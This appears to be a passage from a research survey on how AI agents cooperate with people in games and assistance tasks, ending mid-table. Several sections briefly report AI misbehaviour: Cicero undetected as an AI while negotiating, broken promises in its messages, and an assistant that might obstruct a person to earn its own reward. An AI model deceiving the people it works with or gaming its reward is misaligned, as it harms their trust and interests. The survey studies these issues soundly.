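| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
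| Best response to a cloned human model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

High and Low refer to the values of λ in training. Each score has a standard error of three or four percentage points, so Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, but the difference between Diplodocus and the agent trained with a cloned model could be due to chance. In a larger test among AI agents, Diplodocus scored 28–29% and that agent only 18%.

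Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each said they would most like to cooperate with a Diplodocus agent. They criticised DORA for starting too many fights and misjudging what people would do. But one expert least wanted to work with Diplodocus-High, the tournament's winner, because it seemed to be "very much in it for itself". The penalty makes an agent play more like a human, and many human Diplomacy players are selfish too.

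### Cicero adds conversation

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate in private between turns. An agent trained from scratch would have no reason to invent English, so human data is essential. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) built Cicero by combining human-regularised planning with a language model. They had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included conversations, totalling 12.9 million messages.

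Cicero plans and writes as follows.

1. A model trained on human games predicts what each player will do, given the board and Cicero's conversations with them.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions with the formula above, so that players become more likely to take actions that benefit them. This gives Cicero some protection against lies, because it doubts a promise that would be costly to keep.
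3. Cicero chooses the action with the highest value of Q(a) + λ log τ(a). It uses a small λ, 0.003, so it can depart from human habits when they are clearly bad.
4. It also chooses an action for the person it is writing to. This must be something that person might plausibly do, and the planner picks the option that is best for Cicero.
5. The language model turns the two planned actions into a message, such as a request for support.
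6. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

Cicero restarts its planning whenever it sends or receives a message. Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used a model of human players that predicts everyone's actions together. This captures the effects of negotiation without reproducing the conversations.

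Cicero averaged 25.8% over 40 games in an online league, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The organisers did not tell players that an AI was in their game, and none of the messages during play showed that anyone had noticed.

The result shows that people can play a negotiation game with Cicero and often lose to it, but not how much of Cicero's success came from cooperation. The researchers note that Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it might affect a relationship over the whole game.

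### How much did Cicero's messages matter?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's tactics from its conversation. They first ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero. Three of the copies could send messages. Depending on the game, these messages were unrestricted, limited to moves, or chosen at random from old human games.

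Messages about moves performed best, but they gained an average of 0.2 supply centres more than random messages, well within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. However, copies of Cicero already share a way of playing, so they may need to say less to each other than to a person.

The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Before each turn's negotiations, players entered their planned orders. The researchers counted persuasion as successful if a player then made a different move that someone had suggested. People also marked their own lies and the messages they thought were lies.

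Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. The average number of supply centres at the end of the game is better evidence. Cicero averaged 7.9 as Austria, compared with 1.0 for people. As Italy, which requires more careful coordination, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9.

Cicero was less persuasive than people. Both tried to change another player's move in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other people, compared with 10.9% for Cicero.

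People also trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of its messages to them and in 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet a program that compared promises with moves flagged broken promises in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the flagged promises had actually been broken.

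People also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. By their own account, 273 of their roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero were lies (5.3%), compared with 45 of about 2,280 to other people (2.0%).

Unlike the players in the original league, these people knew they would face an AI, and they became good at identifying it. Cicero's low rate of persuasion could reflect weak arguments or people's reluctance to take advice from a machine. To find out which, researchers would have to give people the same messages under human and AI labels. Either way, Cicero's results came mainly from good tactics, and people did not treat it as they treated a human ally.

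### The same penalty in Hanabi

Hanabi has no opponents, so it is a cleaner test of whether the penalty improves cooperation. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* used a method called piKL3, which applies the penalty in three stages.

1. The researchers clone about 240,000 human games. They then use regularised search with several values of λ to generate new games, and train a model on them that can imitate players of different strengths.
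2. A new agent learns a best response to this model, but chooses the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a). When two actions are about equally good, it therefore takes the one that a person would be more likely to take.
3. During play, the agent searches ahead before each move to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

Fifty-six testers each played one game with piKL3, one with an ordinary best response to a cloned model, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. Usernames were random, and the agents paused before moving to hide their identity. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

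| Testers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The two other testers were newcomers. The overall averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the agents' lead over human experts is only suggestive. The experts did best with each other, probably because they knew the same published conventions. Most of them also play on websites other than the one that supplied the agents' training data.

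Both agents had learned from human games, so only the comparison between them is evidence about the penalty's effect. In a second experiment, experts played over 100 games with each agent. They averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the ordinary best response (p = 0.097), and got a perfect score in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the best response (p = 0.058). These differences all favour piKL3, but they are not conclusive, and the better human model and the search may account for part of them.

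The method also needs a lot of data and computation. Generating the games for the first stage took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. Off-Belief Learning, by contrast, uses no human games, yet it achieves much of the desired cooperation with people in Hanabi.

### Self-play drivers

Driving is a mixed-motive game because drivers want to reach their own destinations quickly, but none wants a crash. It also has many conventions, such as who goes first at a four-way stop. Cars trained through self-play can develop their own conventions, and a reward for reaching the destination safely does not rule out driving there in reverse.

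Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers with the same kind of weighted sum of self-play loss and penalty as the human proxies in the Hanabi challenge. The penalty is

D(τ, π) = Σₐ τ(a) log[τ(a)/π(a)]

This penalty reverses the roles of τ and π in the divergence, so it is largest when the agent almost never does what people often do. The Diplomacy penalty is largest when the agent takes actions that people almost never take.

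*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a system that used no human driving data and still produced cautious, natural-looking driving. *SPACeR* (2025) credits GIGAFLOW with showing that self-play can produce robust drivers at scale, but warns that such drivers may still fail to coordinate safely with people.

GIGAFLOW still relied on some human knowledge. Its designers had to tune nine separate reward terms and vary the simulation in several ways, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). A designer can write a known convention like staying in the right lane into the reward, but this is harder for habits that nobody has written down, such as how large a gap people leave before they pull out.

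Cornelisse and colleagues tested how little human data they needed to replace this tuning. Their driving agents earned 1 for reaching the destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The researchers trained a policy to imitate a small sample of human driving and used it as τ. Each agent then trained by self-play for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

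They tested the agents in 10,000 new traffic scenes, where all the other road users followed recorded human paths.

| Human driving data | Collisions that were the agent's fault | Left the road | Arrived without any collision or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
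| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. A leading imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The agents behaved better around other road users, as a human-compatible driver must, but they also left the road more often, so the share of fully successful trips hardly changed until the researchers used more data.

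Recorded road users cannot brake, wave someone through or become impatient in response to the agent, and they will drive into a stopped car. The test therefore measures whether an agent fits in with what people did on one occasion, but not whether it can work out with them who goes first at a junction.

Other recent projects vary this method. *SPACeR* uses a large model of human driving as its reference instead of a small clone. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to adapt a driver to another city. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play, in which the same policy controls a car and up to ten other vehicles, with training a single car in simulated traffic. Both worked about equally well, although the self-play agents had twice as many training updates, so self-play is evidently not always what makes a simulated driver good.

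### Chess with a weaker partner

The penalty pushes an agent to act like a person. An agent could instead keep its own style but choose actions that a weaker partner can follow up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two team versions of chess, where each team had a strong and a weak player.

- In "tag team", a coin toss before every move decides which of the two partners makes it. They cannot consult each other.
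- In "hand and brain", the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses the move.

Ordinary chess engines choose moves as if they will also make all of their side's later moves. An engine that shares a side with a weak partner may therefore enter a position that is winning only if the partner finds a brilliant next move, which the partner will probably miss.

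The weak player was Maia, a program that imitates people at a chosen level, here roughly the 20th percentile of players on a popular chess website. The conventional strong player was Leela, an open-source engine that learned by self-play. The researchers built three alternatives to Leela:

- **Tree** searches ahead using Maia's own judgements about moves and positions.
- **Expector** considers every way the next two coin tosses could fall, predicts what each player would do, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
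- **Attuned** is a copy of Leela with further training on games in which Leela and Maia play together.

Each new agent and its Maia played against Leela and another Maia. The researchers counted a draw as half a win. All three agents scored above 50% in both versions. Expector did best in tag team, with 66%, and Tree did best in hand and brain, with 60%.

The same agents lose badly to Leela at ordinary chess, with Expector scoring 14% and Tree less than 1%. Using Maia itself as the strong player did not work, so being weaker or more human-like was not enough. This is unusually direct evidence that a more skilled agent can be a less compatible partner, because skill and compatibility were measured with the same engines.

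The researchers also calculated how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In tag team, Expector's moves reduced it by an average of 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But the moves of Expector's Maia partner reduced it by an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's Maia partner.

Some of that gain came from setting traps for the opposing Maia, the weak player on the other team. Expector did this better than Leela and was also better at helping its own partner, so its tag-team score measures more than cooperation. Expector also had models of all three other players, and nobody would have such a model of a particular person. The partners were all programs. Maia imitates people's moves well enough to make the result promising, but a person might also learn from the engine's moves or resent its choice of piece.

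### Rewarding an agent for the person's gain

In all these systems, the agent still tries to win, arrive or score, but a person on its team may also want something else. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent studied this in Honor of Kings, a video game for two teams of five. They had earlier let people and agents propose plans to each other during a game. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, they instead changed the agent's reward.

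The researchers describe a coin behind an obstacle that only the agent can move. If the agent pushes the obstacle aside and takes the coin, the team succeeds but the person has done nothing. If it pulls the obstacle out of the way, the person can take the coin. In Honor of Kings, players want to win, but they also want a high personal rating, exciting moments and a good share of the game's resources.

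The Tencent team found that simply adding the person's success to the agent's reward could teach the agent useless habits and make it worse at the game. A good player will often succeed without help, and the agent is then rewarded for whatever it was doing at the time.

They therefore reward only the improvement. Let G be the discounted total of the person's rewards for reaching their own goals, and let V₀(s) be the value of G that one would expect from game state s if the person played with the original agent. The human gain from action a is

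Δ(s, a) = E[G | s, a] − V₀(s)

Training has two stages.

1. The original agent, with its policy frozen, plays many games with a model of a human player. A network learns to predict V₀(s) from the results.
2. The researchers freeze that network and train the agent further. A second network learns the average gain from helpful actions in each state, Δ̄(s), ignoring any action whose gain is zero or negative.

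The agent adjusts the probability of a helpful action according to

A(s, a) + α[Δ(s, a) − Δ̄(s)]

Here A(s, a) measures how much the action improved the team's prospects compared with the agent's estimate, and α sets the weight of the human gain. Suppose a player would normally earn 10 points towards their goals. If the agent protects them and they earn 14, the gain is 4. If helpful actions in that situation usually add 3, the second term is α(4 − 3), or +α. If the agent leaves and the player still earns 10, the gain is zero and the agent gets no credit. Part of the training uses all-agent teams so that the agent keeps its ability to win.

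The baseline is what the person would achieve with the original agent as a teammate, rather than alone. An agent can therefore show a gain just by no longer taking resources the person wanted.

Thirty experienced players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%, tested the agents. Each joined four agents against a fixed opposing team. With the new agent, the less skilled group came closer to the top group's results on their personal goals, and most participants said they had a better experience.

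The study is small, but it measures something that a team's win rate leaves out. Its method depends on the designers knowing what people want. They based the rewards on goals from a survey of the participants and did not try to infer what each player wanted in a given game. Someone who had joined to practise fighting alone would have received the same help as everyone else.

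## 2021 to 2026: how people score, judge and adapt to AI partners

Since 2021, several studies have directly measured whether people understood an agent, wanted to play with it again or did most of the adjusting. A team's score doesn't show these things, and the results often differ from what the scores would suggest. Some people strongly disliked a partner they scored well with, and others adapted to an agent without scoring any better.

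### Hanabi players who disliked a high-scoring partner

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which had the highest self-play score of any hand-written agent at the time. They expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it, because its training had prepared it to play with unfamiliar partners.

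Twenty-nine adults each played three games with one agent and three with the other, in sessions of about two hours over video calls. The researchers varied the order and did not reveal which agent was which. After every game, participants rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", on a seven-point scale. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

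The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, and found it more reliable and easier to understand. They also thought it played Hanabi better. They were split only on which agent required more mental effort.

Three participants chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot even though they scored far higher with the Other-Play agent. Each reached 24 of 25 points in a game with Other-Play. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with it, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

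Participants complained that the Other-Play agent ignored their hints. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some found it undemanding only because they had stopped trying to work with it, so low mental effort is not always a good sign.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the Other-Play agent much lower than the 10 novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. Human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards, but the experiment allowed neither.

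With only one agent of each kind, the study could not show that people dislike learned partners in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, suggests that they don't. In it, 241 people played with a wider range of agents. SmartBot and Other-Play got similar ratings, and agents trained with Off-Belief Learning got some of the highest. People reacted badly to moves that looked irrational. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between the team's score and people's ratings of its teamwork was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in the ratings.

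How a learned agent was trained may matter more than the fact that it learned. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. The students then rated how cooperative each partner seemed on 14 statements, using a scale from 1 to 6. Human partners averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4.

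Rainbow's poor rating is to be expected, because it had learned by playing with only one partner, Piers. After playing with each partner but before rating it, the students found out whether it was human. This may have widened the rating gap between people and Piers, but it cannot explain the much larger gap between Piers and Rainbow.

### Warmth and the choice to play again

Both players in Hanabi receive the same score, so a partner can be confusing or incompetent but has no reason to be selfish. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) used a mixed-motive game called Coins, in which players can raise their own score by being selfish. Two players move around a small grid where coins appear in each player's colour. Players earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but if they take a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The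 pair does best when each player collects only their own colour.

The researchers used self-play to train selfish agents, which sought reward only for themselves, and prosocial agents, which sought equal rewards for both players. The selfish agents learned to take coins of either colour, so their combined score stayed near zero. The prosocial agents collected fewer coins but learned to leave the other player's coins alone. The researchers also varied competence by making a clumsy version of each agent, replacing half of its moves with random ones.

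They then ran three studies with people recruited online.

1. In the first, 101 people played 12 one-minute games, three with each of the four agents. After each game, they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent seemed. After every second game, they said which of the last two agents they preferred.
2. In the second, 99 people did the same with payoffs adjusted so that nobody could lose points.
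3. In the third, 301 people played one game with a single agent, rated it, and chose whether to play the next game with it or alone.

Participants earned money for their points, so the choice in the third study had consequences that a stated opinion does not.

People generally preferred the prosocial agents. The table shows how well three kinds of information accounted for people's preferences, measured by R² (higher is better). The two studies used different versions of R², so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

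| Information used to predict preferences | First study: stated preference | Third study: choice of partner |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent or agents the person played with | 0.362 | 0.188 |
| The person's own score | 0.363 | 0.101 |
| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.436 | 0.242 |

In the third study, each unit of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of choosing to play with the agent again by 2.10, which would raise an even chance to 68%. Warmth remained a significant predictor after controlling for the score.

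The researchers set the agents' selfishness themselves, and it strongly affected how warm the agents seemed. Still, people who liked an agent for some other reason may have rated it as warm afterwards.

Unexpectedly, people in the first two studies tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent. In the third, perceived competence made no significant difference. McKee and colleagues do not settle on a reason. One possibility is that a skilful selfish agent takes more of the person's coins, which would fit the finding that people preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient one.

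Some participants described "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent, while others felt guilty about taking coins from a prosocial one.

### One agent at two speeds

Agents can also be hard to work with because they act too fast. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) tested one self-play Overcooked policy at two speeds. At its native speed, the agent acted on every frame of the game. The slowed version waited between actions for intervals drawn from recordings of people playing together.

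Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk played 20 episodes each. The final samples were 91 people with the fast agent and 85 with the slowed one. The researchers compared these mixed teams with 62 pairs of people and with pairs of agents, using the ratio

mixed-team score / max(all-human score, all-AI score)

where each score is the average number of soups delivered. A ratio above 1 means that mixed teams did better than both other kinds of team. If pairs of people averaged 8 soups, pairs of agents 10 and mixed teams 6, the ratio would be 0.6.

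| Agent's speed | Participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 91 | 0.13 |
| Human | 85 | 0.75 |

Slowing the agent brought human-agent teams much closer to the best alternative, but they still delivered fewer soups than pairs of people (p = 0.04) or pairs of slowed agents (p = 0.03).

The ratio also exaggerates the improvement, because slowing the agent lowered the all-AI score in the denominator. With made-up numbers, a ratio of 0.13 and an all-AI score of 50 soups would mean the team made 6.5 soups, while a ratio of 0.75 and an all-AI score of 8 would mean it made 6. Roessling and colleagues write that slowing the agent did not improve the team's overall performance.

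They found clearer evidence of better coordination in how the teams divided the work. With the fast agent, people did more than the agent at every stage, from filling pots to plating and delivering soup. The slowed agent handled more of the onions, and people concentrated on plating and delivery. A measure of how evenly the two shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39 (p < 0.001).

The two speeds were tested in separate studies with different participants, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. The policy had also trained only with partners as fast as itself, so it had no experience with slower human partners. Training with partners of various speeds might help without making the agent slower.

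### Who adapts to whom

When people practise together in Overcooked, they gradually coordinate better. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) found that this did not happen when people played with a learned agent. Over successive episodes, people adapted by taking on a growing share of the deliveries, but the team's score stayed about the same.

An agent that also adapts may get more out of repeated play. *CooT* (2025) describes an agent that uses earlier rounds with a partner to adjust how it plays. Thirty-six people each played four blocks of eight rounds, with the same agent throughout each block. Half chose CooT as their favourite partner, and participants often said that it improved from round to round.

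A designer can also leave the agent unchanged and help the person anticipate what it will do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in Overcooked (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*).

1. They recorded the agent playing with copies of itself and with other agents at three levels of skill.
2. They trained a separate network to predict the agent's next few actions from the game so far.
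3. During games with people, the screen showed these predictions as arrows and icons.

With the display, teams performed better and people better understood what was happening. The researchers tested it with both self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents. The agents had not changed, so the improvement must have come from how people used the information. In the friendly corridor, such a display would show Ana which way the agent was about to step, so she could get past without knowing its convention in advance.

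### Evidence from decision aids

Researchers have studied people working with AI far more widely outside games. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. As Roessling and colleagues did, the paper compared human-AI teams with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. It measured the difference with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

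Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). An AI system can therefore improve a person's work even when the system would have done better by itself.

When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two usually beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

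| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The type of task mattered too. Combinations underperformed in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). The estimate was positive for tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 results and the gain could have been due to chance.

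Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and argued that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical experiment was a single session with 30 decisions and no practice. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right.

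The table shows the estimated g, again compared with the better of person or AI alone, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| | No feedback on answers | Feedback on answers |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Explanations seem to have helped mainly when people could check them against the right answer. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development called the earlier verdict on human–AI teams "overly pessimistic" in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (October 2026).

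The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that verdict but does not establish the opposite. The intervals for both estimates with feedback include zero, and only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. No experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that deliberately vary feedback.

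Most of these studies are also about decision aids, which are very different from agents trained in populations. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Someone who distrusts such advice can ignore it, but an Overcooked agent moves at the same time as its human partner, who can't stop it from blocking a doorway or putting the wrong ingredient in the pot.

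The point about learning may still apply to games. Players get feedback on results, such as whether a soup was delivered or a card was playable, but they rarely find out why their partner acted as it did. The display that Wang, Chen and colleagues added to Overcooked partly addresses this by showing what the agent is likely to do next, though not why.

### Limits of the game studies

People have even less time to learn in the game studies. In the CECP study by Zhang and colleagues, the whole experiment took a median of 34 minutes. People played only one game with each kind of agent, as in the study by Chaudhary and colleagues. These designs can compare first impressions, but they cannot show which agent people would work best with after an hour. People's play can change quickly. In the 2021 Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the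 first (p = 0.009).

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used Overcooked games of 2,400 steps (four minutes) instead of the usual 400 or 600, partly to see how well agents adapt during a game. Each participant still played only one game with each agent.

The range of tasks is also narrow. Zhang and colleagues tested people in two kitchens, as did Chaudhary and colleagues. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), a study of people's preferences, used the five standard kitchens. A method's ranking can change from one kitchen to the next, so success in two is weak evidence about kitchens in general and even weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

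Researchers can also easily mistake the quirks of one agent for the effects of its training method. Roessling and colleagues used a single policy, so their results are open to this error. Zhang and colleagues reduced the risk by drawing each participant's agents from eight separate training runs per method.

Many participants are strangers recruited online for a small payment, and researchers have to decide whose data to keep. Roessling and colleagues excluded people who did not finish or did not take part in the cooking. They kept 176 of the 210 people who played with an agent, but only 124 of the 226 who played with another person. If the remaining human pairs were unusually committed, they set too high a standard for the human-agent teams.

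Comparisons with skilled people can also be unreliable. In the study by Sarkar and colleagues, where the CoMeDi agent outscored an expert human partner, only eight participants played with the expert, and they did so in person after playing with all the agents. The extra practice should have raised the expert's score, but the different setting makes the small difference hard to interpret.

Other studies avoid these problems by using human proxies, which are cheap and can play thousands of games. But a proxy usually can't learn the agent's habits, as people seem to have done in Carroll and colleagues' study. It also doesn't get frustrated and give up, or prefer one partner to another.

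Studies with people also tend to fix the person's goal in advance. Roessling and colleagues paid participants 20 cents for each soup the team delivered, and the Fictitious Co-Play study paid 10 cents. These payments give the person a reason to pursue the same goal as the agent, which makes scores easier to compare. But these experiments cannot test whether an agent would notice, or help, if the person wanted something else.

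## 2016 to 2026: from teammate to assistant

In Overcooked, a soup is worth 20 points both in training and when a person joins the game, so the agent may have to work out how its partner moves but doesn't have to work out what its partner wants. Someone who asks an assistant for help could want almost anything, may describe it badly and may change their mind. Even the human-gain reward in the Honor of Kings study relied on goals the designers had listed in advance. A high score in a game with a known reward is not evidence that an agent can work out what someone wants, or act sensibly before it is sure.

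### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its standard form. An assistance game has two players, a person (H) and an assistant (A), and consists of:

- a set of states s, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ) that gives the probability of each next state;
- a set Θ of possible goals, one of which, θ, is the person's actual goal;
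- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), which both players receive;
- a distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over starting states and goals, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, and then see what the other did. Together they try to maximise

J(πᴴ, πᴬ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬ; θ) ]

The assistant is rewarded for achieving the person's goal, which is different from wanting the same thing for itself. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee, not start wanting coffee.

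Suppose a cook wants either onion soup or tomato soup, with equal probability. The assistant gains 1 if it fetches the right ingredient and loses 1 if it fetches the wrong one. It can also watch the cook's first move, which reveals the goal, but it loses 0.1 for waiting. Guessing earns the assistant ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0 on average, and watching first earns it 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

| Assistant | Every cook wants onion soup | Half want onion, half want tomato |
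|---|---|---|
| Fetches onions at once | 1 | 0 |
| Watches first | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first column shows the case of an agent trained with one fixed reward. Watching lowers its reward by 0.1 and gives it no useful information, so training eliminates watching. More training will make the agent faster at fetching onions, but no better at finding out whether anyone wants them. But watching would be better even if 90% of cooks wanted onion soup, because fetching onions immediately would earn only 0.8.

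The person also has a reason to make their goal clear. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02, and making one of each earns 1. But if the person makes two staples, the robot will infer that they prefer staples and make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02, the person gains 4.1. A robot that assumes people always act as they would without it will therefore misread people who are trying to teach it.

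As with a hint in Hanabi, this only works if both players interpret the move the same way. Two programs trained together could agree that one paperclip means "make staples", and no person would know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal solution unrealistically assumes the players can coordinate perfectly before the person learns the goal.

Later theory makes similar assumptions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person can calculate what the robot believes at every step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for the person and the assistant to learn near-optimal policies over repeated rounds, but the person, like the assistant, has to follow a prescribed method.

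### AssistanceZero: helping to build an unknown house

Earlier experiments with assistance games involved fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Both can place and remove blocks on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. The pair gains 1 point for each correct change and loses 1 point for each wrong one. The assistant needs to know little about the blueprint to help dig a foundation, but a lot to add decorations.

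A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, learned to do almost nothing. The assistant gains a point for a correct block and loses one for a wrong block, so placing a block it is 70% sure about earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, while placing one it is 40% sure about loses 0.2. An untrained assistant is usually wrong, so it first learns to stop building. PPO improved slightly when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for placing the right ones. But they warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks might prevent the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

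Their solution, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go through self-play. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, which requires knowing the rules and who wins. In an assistance game, the reward and the person's next move both depend on a goal the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero uses a network to predict them from the game so far.

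1. The search tries an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have looked good so far or that the network recommends.
2. The network predicts what the person might do, and the search draws one of these actions at random.
3. The network estimates which type of block belongs at each position. The search uses these probabilities to calculate the average reward over possible goals, Σ p(θ | history) R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ).
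4. The search repeats this many times, looking further ahead, and the assistant favours the actions it tried most often.
5. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the rewards, the true blueprint and the person's actual moves.

The table shows results with a simulated person and houses that were not used in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
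|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO comes from how it learned.

The assistant used a search method from self-play, but it trained with a fixed model of a person and learned a best response to that model. To build the model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, half of the games with a human assistant. They then compared several kinds of model by how much of a house each built on its own.

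| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 95% |
| AlphaZero, trained to build as fast as possible | 82% | 100% |
| Cloned model | 9% | 71% |
| Cloned model with human-regularised search | 26% | 91% |

The last model uses the same kind of search as the Diplomacy agents, and the best assistants were trained with models of this type. Assistants trained with a reward-maximising builder did worst when paired with other human models, much as Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents did badly with a human proxy in Overcooked.

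In a study, 16 people each practised building a house alone, then built it four more times in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human. The imitation-trained assistant had first learned to predict a simulated builder's moves without seeing the blueprint, and then to copy a human assistant.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating (1 to 5) |
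|---|---|
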